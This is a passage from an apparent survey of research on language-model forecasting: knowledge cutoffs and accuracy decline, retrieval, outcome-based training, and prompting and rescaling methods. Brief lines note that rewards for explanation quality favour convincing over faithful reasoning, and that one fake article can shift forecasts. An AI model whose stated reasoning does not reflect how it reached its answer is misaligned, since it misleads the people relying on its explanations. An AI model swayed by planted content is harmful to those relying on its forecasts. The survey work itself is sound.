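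This produced 16,783 true-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, about 17 a day in total. One from early 2024 was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. Another was about the price of a new Google phone, with four price ranges as the choices. The article's publication date counts as the date of the outcome, so questions dated before a model's cutoff mostly test memory, and later ones test forecasting.

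In the main test the models received no articles and had to pick an answer instead of giving a probability. The score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong. Guessing would give 50% on true-false questions and 25% on multiple-choice ones. Accuracy is cruder than the Brier score because it treats a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

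Between the start and end of the period, the eight models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Refusals account for part of the true-false decline. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B fell from 57.8% in 2020 to 36.0% in 2024, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it increasingly refused to answer. The decline remains when Dai and colleagues exclude refusals.

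They describe a gradual decline in the months before the cutoff and a faster one after it. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, fits this pattern well on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 70.6% in 2020 and 2021, 66.8% in 2022, 56.4% in 2023 and 51.6% in 2024. The table shows the average change from one year to the next for the five models with a known cutoff. The changes are relative, so a fall of 18.54% would lower an accuracy of 60% to about 49%.

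| Model | Reported cutoff | True-false, before cutoff | True-false, after cutoff | Multiple-choice, before cutoff | Multiple-choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −12.41% | −6.26% | −11.78% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.31% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
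| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −3.68% | −4.46% | −4.07% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons. The figures also combine the drop when answers are no longer in the training data with any further decline as the cutoff recedes. Claude's 12.41% measures only the first, because each month of its results after April 2024 is compared with a month a year earlier, before the cutoff. GPT-3.5 shows the later decline over the longest period, with more than three years of questions after its cutoff. From 2022 to 2024 its accuracy fell only from 59.4% to 56.1% on true-false questions and from 44.4% to 43.1% on multiple-choice ones, though its true-false accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

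Dai and colleagues tracked the decline by fitting a straight line to each model's multiple-choice accuracy since January 2020 and refitting it as they added each new month. For Llama-3-8B, the line fell by about 0.06% a month when the data ended around the model's cutoff, and by about 0.13% a month when the data ran to the end of 2023, nine months later. Because the later fit still includes all the earlier months, this doubling of the slope implies that accuracy fell considerably faster in the latest ones.

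### Missing facts and out-of-date language

Dai and colleagues offer two causes for the decline. The first is missing facts. If a model's training text ended in May, it cannot take account of a June resignation when it forecasts a July vote. The second is out-of-date language. Names, terms and topics change, and a model trained on older text may handle newer text badly even when the prompt includes it.

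Putting news articles in the prompt should help with the first problem more than the second. For each question, a keyword search retrieved five articles from an archive that ended on a chosen date, which was never later than the day before the outcome. Mixtral was more accurate when the archive ended later, and its accuracy dropped soon after each end date. But Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its knowledge cutoff than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieved articles, perhaps because irrelevant ones distracted it. Accuracy still declined over the years, whatever the archive's end date.

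The researchers then gave the models the article behind each question, which turned forecasting into reading comprehension. Accuracy rose to around 90% for most models, and Mixtral's refusals fell from 14–28% without articles to 0.5–4.2%. Yet most models still did worse on later questions. Missing facts can hardly explain this, because the articles contained the answers, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date. Alternatively, later articles may have been harder to read or later questions less clear. The researchers also switched to different question-writing models in October 2024, which could have affected results for the last few months.

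Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, separate a text's age from its difficulty. They trained small models of 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year, and tested every model on text from every year. If *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*, the excess loss is

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

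Subtracting the loss of the model trained on year *t* corrects for how hard that year's text is to predict. The remaining loss grew steadily with the gap between the training year and the test year, and it grew more when the test text was later than the training text than when it was earlier. This is good evidence that text goes out of date as training material. However, it doesn't separate changes in language from changes in facts, because a new prime minister's name adds to the loss just as a new slang word does.

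### Reported and effective cutoffs

The table gives the cutoff dates that developers report. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of that source that best matches what the model learned. A model can have several effective cutoffs, since its Wikipedia text may end in a different year from its news or legal texts.

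To measure the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the researchers collected about 5,000 heavily edited pages as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated a model's perplexity on the opening of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If a city's page names a new mayor from 2020 onwards, a model trained mostly on older copies will have lower perplexity on the versions that name the previous mayor. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month, averaged the rest, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

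For models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the lowest point came in that month, but for models trained on RedPajama, which included a copy from March 2023, it came in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023. Much of it arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases contain many old pages. Software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly. The number of copies also matters. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and a model trained without the repeats had no sharp low point and an earlier effective cutoff.

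Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to where the training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity missed the end date by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models. The paper's own test missed by 0.85 years. It gives a model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and finds the first year for which the model gives "is" or "will" a higher probability than "was". But part of perplexity's error is the gap that Cheng and colleagues set out to find, between the date of the newest text in the data and the period most of the text comes from.

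Perplexity also requires access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events since 2021 and looks for dates at which the answers abruptly get worse. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which has a reported cutoff of January 2025, fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its reported cutoff, while scores for xAI's Grok-4 dropped close to its reported cutoff. Refusals also affect these scores, because the prompt told models to admit when they did not know.

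A model can also know less about the months just before its cutoff because less has been written about them. When developers collect their training text, people have had years to write about an old election but only weeks to write about last month's. Dai and colleagues think this explains the gradual decline in the months before the cutoff.

A reported cutoff can also be too early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with a reported cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, although it might have guessed this from October reports of a planned visit. Errors in either direction make the comparison in Daily Oracle less clear, because some months that test memory are counted as testing forecasting, or the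 reverse.

### Whether later questions are harder

Falling accuracy is evidence of missing knowledge only if the questions stay equally difficult. In Daily Oracle, accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, including those with cutoffs in 2023 and 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because training sets contain more text from before that date, and because more websites have since blocked the programs that collect it. Accuracy would also fall faster if the questions became harder around that time.

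The questions have other faults. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they admit this judgement is subjective. One example is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. They also trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It reached up to 80% on the multiple-choice questions, above the average of any of the eight models in any year. The wording evidently gives away many answers, so an accuracy well above 25% is not by itself evidence of foresight. Such clues would produce a decline in accuracy only if they weakened over time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method that removes one source of clues, the answer options, by generating news questions that call for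 a short written answer.

Dai and colleagues found no clear trend when they tested questions written by people on forecasting platforms, which they attribute to poor questions, sparse coverage before late 2022 and a changing mix of topics. Accuracy can also vary with the date of the questions for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Thomas and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, did better on more recent questions in a set based on news from 2007 to 2020, all of it well before the models' cutoffs.

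A fall in performance is more telling if it occurs at each model's own cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports this pattern for two newer models, while human forecasters found the questions on either side of the cutoff about equally hard. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for such falls using *FinCutBench*, which has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Accuracy settled at a lower level in different months for different models, whereas harder questions would have lowered every model's accuracy in the same months. However, the questions are about facts already published, so they test what the models remember rather than how well they forecast.

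### Newer models and the link to forecasts

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested newer models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and found no decline. Four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models all scored slightly better on questions that resolved after June 2025 than on those that resolved before 2025. The study treats the later questions as falling after the cutoff, but it lists cutoffs later than June 2025 for three of the Claude models. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a listed cutoff of March 2025, and its Brier score still improved from 0.211 to 0.183. It likely avoided a decline partly because it remembered few outcomes of the earlier questions, since a model that remembered them would have scored close to zero. The later questions may also have been easier, since the Qwen models improved by a similar amount despite their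 2023 cutoffs.

Even where a model's knowledge does end at the cutoff, showing that its forecasts depend on that knowledge requires separate evidence. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested how well four recent models remembered the outcomes of 1,300 past Polymarket questions. They then had the models forecast open questions and, since the outcomes were still unknown, compared the forecasts with the market price. Forecasts were closer to the price where a model better remembered the ten most similar past questions.

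Models' forecasts were worse when they misremembered similar questions than when they had no memory of them. Bhaskara and colleagues estimate that a model that misremembered the outcomes of all ten similar questions would have a squared error 0.20 higher than one that recalled the outcomes correctly but got some details wrong. A model with no memory of them would have an error only 0.07 higher than that same baseline. These are correlations, and the researchers point out that broad training coverage of a subject could improve both memory and forecasts without one causing the other.

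## Adding news and training on outcomes: from a 2024 research system to Mantic

Developers can improve a model's forecasts by adding retrieval, which supplies facts from after its knowledge cutoff, or by training it on outcomes. Testing the same model with and without each addition shows roughly how much of its accuracy comes from stored knowledge, how much from the news, and how much from judgement that training can improve.

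### A research system from 2024

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early system that came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. They collected yes/no questions from five forecasting platforms and kept 914 for the final test, all published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without news, most of the 14 models had Brier scores around 0.25 or worse, no better than answering 50% every time. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the crowd forecasts on the platforms.

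The system handles a question in five steps:

1. **Search.** A language model writes search queries. One prompt asks for queries about the question itself, and another first breaks it into sub-questions. For an election, the first might find only polls, while the second also finds articles on campaign finances and the economy. The system searches two news services for articles published before the date of the simulated forecast.
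2. **Filtering.** GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops those with low ratings.
3. **Summarising.** GPT-3.5 summarises what each remaining article contributes to the question, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the prompt.
4. **Forecasting.** GPT-4 makes three forecasts, each with a different prompt. The best of these prompts has it argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, give a first estimate, and then check that estimate against historical frequencies. A specially trained copy of GPT-4 makes three more.
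5. **Combining.** The system takes a trimmed mean of the six, an average that limits the influence of outlying forecasts.

To fine-tune GPT-4, Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 written forecasts on older questions and kept the 13,253 that scored better than the crowd. They threw out any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, because training on bold guesses that happened to come true would have taught the model overconfidence. They then trained it to imitate the 6,000 most recent of the remaining texts, including the reasoning, although they had judged each text only by its final number.

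The full system scored 0.179. Removing its parts one at a time shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without news or special training | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with news | 0.186 |
| Full system, with news and the specially trained copy | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News accounts for 0.020 of the total improvement of 0.027. The first row already includes the system's prompts but barely improves on GPT-4's score of 0.208 with a simple prompt, so careful prompting contributed little here. The system also rarely gave low probabilities, even when the crowd was nearly certain an event would not happen. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the models hedge.

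Later systems benefit from news too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one in which the model chooses what to search for, reads the results and searches again. It scored 0.085 with search and 0.116 without. With the market price but no search, it scored 0.103, an improvement about 42% as large as the one from search, presumably because the traders who set the price had read much of the same news. With both, it scored 0.075. *Hindcast* (2026) gave nine models access to an archive of older documents, and the Brier scores of eight improved. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179.

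### Training on what happened

Halawi and colleagues trained their model to imitate good answers that it and another model had written. In outcome training, the model makes several new attempts at each question, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to how well each attempt scored. Suppose three attempts end in forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the rewards are 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with an average of 0.81. The algorithm makes the text of the first attempt less probable and that of the third more probable, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average.

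Training on one such question pushes the model towards answering 100%. Over many similar questions, some of which resolve No, these pushes cancel out when the forecast equals the frequency of the event, because the Brier score is strictly proper. But this reward depends only on the final number, so it reinforces whatever reasoning came before a good forecast, whether or not that reasoning describes how the model arrived at the forecast.

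In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained it on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software, and put recent headlines in the prompt. On 1,265 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, though some of that gain came from averaging seven forecasts. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202 and the market price 0.151.

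The training was unstable at first. The standard algorithm divides the distance of each attempt's score from the group average by the spread of the group's scores, which makes a disastrous forecast count for little more than a mediocre one. With this division, 39% of the model's forecasts fell within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, only 8% did, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, and an optional bonus for the quality of the explanation. This bonus favours explanations that the grading software scores highly, which is closer to rewarding convincing reasoning than faithful reasoning.

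Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-as-Label* that outcome training also improved a larger model, Qwen3-32B, lowering its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error.

### Mantic's experiment

Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, combined outcome training with much more thorough research. It describes the experiment in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Mantic's system works in two phases. In the research phase, search agents collect information and summarise it into a prompt. To predict whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, for example, they would look for reports of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information on the state of Venezuela's economy.

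In the prediction phase, another model reads the summary and forecasts when the event will next happen. It describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and assigns each a probability distribution over dates. If scenario *k* has weight *w*ₖ and puts a probability *F*ₖ(*d*) on the event happening by the deadline *d*, the forecast is

*P*(event by *d*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*F*ₖ(*d*).

For example, a model might give 30% weight to a scenario in which peace talks succeed, with an 80% chance of a treaty by the deadline, and 70% weight to a stalemate, with a 10% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Writing the forecast this way makes the model account for the deadline explicitly, and extending the deadline can never lower the probability.

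Mantic trained only the prediction model, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Mantic generated about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", ran the research phase once for each, and stored the resulting prompts. The model attempted each question eight times and received a reward based on the Brier score. Mantic found that a logarithmic reward, which is also strictly proper, made training less stable, perhaps because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

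The test used yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies the same trained model, puts their number at 113. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the true outcome, its score on a question is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*).

Answering 50% every time scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability on the true outcome from about 65% to 69%.

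Mantic also trained the model without the research or the scenario-building tools. The model gained only 3 points instead of 7, and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them. Research and tools therefore added more than 3 points to the model's unaided starting score even before training, and more than 10 when combined with training.

The comparison suggests that outcome training cannot make up for missing evidence. A model that receives only a question can learn to be less overconfident, or to expect that most proposed events will not happen by their deadline. With a research summary in the prompt, it can also learn which kinds of evidence to trust and how far each should move the forecast. Mantic explains the result by saying that research and tools improve the training process as well as the starting point. Mantic added or removed the research and tools together,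 so the experiment does not separate the value of the evidence from that of the scenarios.

Some of the gain could also come from new facts. The training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, but the test questions resolved between May and July 2025, so the model may have learned in training about events that happened after the test questions were asked. The version with research had more opportunity to learn such facts, since it practised writing about recent news. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on questions asked after all their training questions had resolved. With 113 questions, the narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro could easily be chance.

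### Learning to search

Mantic's model could not search for information missing from its stored prompts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a smaller Qwen model run its own searches during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its average number of attempted searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. In a separate run without search, calibration error fell by a similar proportion, from 0.170 to 0.103. This means much of the improvement did not depend on learning to search.

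The trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5, but both were worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the leading models. They had selected questions on which the market was undecided, with prices between 10% and 90%, and the market price still scored 0.189. Training taught the model to state more suitable levels of confidence but did not make it much better at telling which events would happen. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents that research the same event on several dates.

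### Why the trained model helps a team

A model can improve a team's forecast without being its most accurate member, provided its errors differ from the others'. In an invented example, two forecasters answer two questions that both resolve Yes. One gives 90% and 50%, the other 50% and 90%. Each has an average Brier score of 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70% on both questions, which scores 0.09. Two forecasters who gave identical answers would gain nothing from averaging. For a team of *n* with forecasts *f*ᵢ and mean forecast *f̄*, the general rule is

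(*f̄* − *o*)² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *o*)² − (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)².

The team's Brier score equals its members' average score minus the amount by which they disagree. Adding a weak forecaster increases disagreement but also worsens the average score, so a useful member has to be both accurate and different from the others.

Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions and that averaging the two helped little. Its own trained model was about as accurate but made different errors, perhaps because it had learned to forecast from outcomes while the others were general-purpose models. The best combination of five forecasts contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Mantic then removed each model in turn and looked for the best combination without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, followed by removing the trained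 model. Removing any of the others made little or no difference.

These teams would probably do somewhat worse on new questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* describes scoring all 101 permitted combinations on the 113 test questions and choosing the best, so the choice partly reflects luck on those questions.

The same principle explains how a forecaster can add information to a market price even when its own forecasts are less accurate than the price. In Halawi and colleagues' test, averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the Brier score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues simulated a bet on every test question, and their model made $52 on a stake of $433, although its Brier score was much worse than the market's. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced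 between 40% and 60%.

### OpenForecaster and questions made from news

Training on outcomes needs many questions, and people on forecasting platforms write too few. Yes/no questions also give a weak signal, since a model can be right half the time for bad reasons. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* addresses both problems with OpenForesight, a dataset of 52,183 questions that call for a short written answer. A later question made by the same method was who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

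A language model wrote three questions about each of 248,321 news articles. A second model rejected those that the article did not clearly answer, kept the best one per article, and rewrote any text that gave the answer away. Before this rewriting, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training without the rewriting step made the model worse, perhaps because the model learned to look for the answer in the question. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, also reports that training on the uncurated questions lowered performance.

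The researchers used OpenForesight, along with 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, to train OpenForecaster-8B from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is correct. The reward for a written answer is

*R* = 1 + 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is correct, and *R* = −*q*² if it is wrong.

The first 1 is a bonus for being correct, and the rest is a form of Brier score. With the Brier part alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because guessing on hard questions earned it little. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported at 10% confidence, has an expected Brier reward of only 0.01. The bonus raises the expected reward to 0.11, and with it "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Because the bonus does not depend on *q*, the model still maximizes its expected reward for any given answer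 by reporting its honest probability.

The prompts included up to five passages from news published at least a month before the question resolved. Such passages raised the accuracy of several models by 9 to 18% in tests. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b without Mantic's training, even though gpt-oss-120b is about 15 times larger. It gave more correct answers than Qwen3-235B, though fewer than some other large models. Its calibration also improved on general tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting, which suggests that it learned to judge more generally when its answers are likely to be right.

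News outlets report some events late, such as scientific breakthroughs, so articles published before a question's stated date may already describe the outcome. The researchers checked the test set for this but did not check the training set because of the cost.

### When the news contains the answer

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another Qwen3 model trained on OpenForesight. They had a language model check whether the news passages in each prompt mentioned the correct answer. The forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the passages mentioned it, depending on the set of questions, and only 26–33% of the time when they did not.

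Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model reliably picks the correct answer when the prompt includes it among other possibilities, and otherwise has to rely on knowledge stored in its parameters. That may be part of the explanation, but the gap of around 60 percentage points does not measure the effect of retrieval, because the two groups contain different questions. If a party leadership race has an obvious favourite, newspapers will name that person before the vote, and a model may well guess the name without reading them. Earlier articles may not mention an outsider who goes on to win, and that question is hard for any forecaster.

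Suppose a model without news would answer 70% of the first kind of question correctly and 30% of the second, and news raises the first figure to 90% but leaves the second unchanged. The gap between the groups is then 60 points, but news accounts for only 20 of them. A passage that mentions the answer may also be a late report of an event that has already happened, so the model is reading the outcome instead of forecasting it.

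Measuring the effect of retrieval requires asking the same questions with and without the news. The 9–18% improvement in the OpenForecaster tests comes from such a comparison on similar questions and is far smaller than 60 points. But it is an average over all questions, including many for which retrieval found nothing useful, so news could help much more on some questions.

### When news makes forecasts worse

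In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts published before each question was created. The table shows the four models' average accuracy in each category.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
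| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Over all categories, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it. Each category has only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by 4 points, and the differences between categories may be partly chance. Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than always answering 50%. The prompt asked for Yes or No and a "confidence", and the models seem to have sometimes given the probability of Yes and sometimes their confidence in the answer.

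The models' written reasoning suggests three ways in which news can mislead them. The first is a preference for recent events over longer trends. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news said No because the index had been struggling to pass 6,000. After reading about record highs, it gave Yes a 54% chance, but the index was not above 6,050 that day. Still, 54% is close to even odds, and one outcome cannot show that it was too high.

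Rumours caused a clearer mistake. A model was 85% confident that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but switched to predicting that they would after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The headlines described a possibility, while the question required the tariffs to be in force. In another case, the question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and answered Yes. The search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and with those in the prompt the model took MATS to be the show and answered No.

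News can also raise a model's forecasts overall. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small Qwen model forecast 500 questions, of which about 15% resolved Yes. Its average forecast was 33% without news and 49% with it. The news slightly improved its ranking of events by likelihood, but its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127. Forecasts rose with the number of articles retrieved. A search for news about a possible event mostly finds articles that discuss it happening, and the model apparently treated each one as further evidence.

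Such systems are also open to deception: *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that one fake article can change their forecasts.

### Revising a forecast

Good human forecasters change their estimates as news arrives, usually by small amounts. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models with the Metaculus community on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Each model gave one forecast as of the question's date and another after reading the news item. The researchers checked whether the model's forecast rose, fell or stayed the same, and whether this matched the change in the community's forecast over the same period.

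The best model matched the community 35% of the time, hardly more than the 33% expected from choosing among the three at random. Its changes were also usually too small. Models did better when the prompt asked only for the direction of the change, and the best reached 49%. Giving them all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, lowered agreement for the two larger reasoning models.

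These results probably understate what the models could do. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of 2 or 3 percentage points, but the researchers counted even the smallest movement in the community's forecast as a change. Software chose each news item for its similarity to a comment on Metaculus, so the item may not have been what moved the community's forecast. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

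Larger models do benefit from new information. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events on several dates each, using an archive that contained only news published by that date. With research tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed flat. Most of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores are not comparable with those for yes/no questions. The improvement was largest on dates when the models recorded more new evidence. All 12 models still did worse than the market, which scored 0.498. The best model scored 0.546. The researchers excluded questions that their archive covered poorly, so the benefit of research may be smaller on ordinary questions.

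In that test the models started each date with no record of their earlier forecasts. When Ye and colleagues let them carry notes from one date to the next, research took fewer resources, but forecasts improved for only six of the 12. Keeping an earlier forecast in view can even do harm. In *FutureSim* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly updated its forecasts in a simulation where the news archive had stopped growing, and it grew more and more confident until it was badly overconfident.

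## How the question is asked: thirty-eight prompts compared

The same model can give different forecasts from the same news depending on the prompt. The user can ask for a percentage or a story, request one answer or ten, and add instructions on how to reason. Researchers have compared many of these choices and found that combining and rescaling a model's answers often improves accuracy, but adding reasoning instructions rarely does.

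### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask for a percentage. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, and the model can reason before it answers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found it slightly better to have the model write a range first and then its best single figure.

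However, models write percentages as they write any other text, and habit affects which numbers they give. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), four models answered questions about animals, and 89–99% of their percentages were exactly 0 or 100. In forecasting, developers more often report that models hedge. According to *AIA Forecaster*, a model may say 60% when the true probability is 85%, or 95% when the outcome is certain, because "unexpected things might happen".

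A second way is to ask several times and average the answers. In the same report, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five forecasts. Averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones, so if all ten forecasts are hedged, the average will be too. Asking another model to make a final forecast from all ten worked less well than averaging (0.1168), because that model gave too much weight to outliers.

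The third way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the prompt calls for a Yes or No, the forecast is

*p* = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No)).

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45 and "No" 0.30, with the rest on other words, forecasts 0.45/0.75 = 60%. This method takes only one run and can register a change of a tenth of a percentage point. But it does not work with models that return only text, and it can also mislead. Once a model has written "so a rate cut looks likely", the word "Yes" follows almost automatically, and its probability may be close to 1 even if the model would have stated 70%. Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, but this average reflects how sure the model is of its wording as well as of the event.

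Studies disagree on whether stated or token probabilities are better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even for identical answers. In *Depth or Description?*, token probabilities led to fewer confident errors, but the calibration errors were similar, at 0.095 for token probabilities and 0.089 for stated ones. Token probabilities can also be extreme. For Google's Gemma, 94.7% of them were below 1% or above 99%.

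The fourth way is to ask for a story set after the event, in which a character mentions the outcome. Repeating the request many times gives a frequency for each outcome. A story resembles the text the model learned to continue in pretraining, and a model may write one when it would refuse to make a prediction. But writers choose endings for drama as well as likelihood, and estimating a single percentage may take a hundred stories.

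### Rescaling a hedged forecast

If a model always hedges, its developers can correct the number afterwards. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds, or logit, of a probability, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

logit(new *p*) = *a* × logit(*p*) + *b*

A value of *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards it. The constant *b* raises or lowers all the forecasts. When *b* is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power *a*. *AIA Forecaster* uses *a* = √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier research on combining forecasts.

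| Stated forecast | Odds | Odds to the power √3 | Rescaled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 80% | 4 | 11.0 | 92% |
| 90% | 9 | 45.0 | 98% |

Suppose a model gives 80% to events that happen 90% of the time. Rescaling those forecasts to 92% improves the expected Brier score from 0.100 to 0.090. If the model was already calibrated and the events happen 80% of the time, the same change worsens the score from 0.160 to 0.174. This coefficient also doesn't fully correct the hedging in the report's own example. Turning 60% into 85% would take an *a* of about 4.3, which would also turn 80% into 99.7%.

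Rescaling improved the system's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than averaging ten forecasts had. Coefficients fitted to an older set of questions helped less, giving 0.1104. Rewording the prompt did little to reduce hedging. Rescaling makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse, so the method depends on most of the original forecasts being on the right side.

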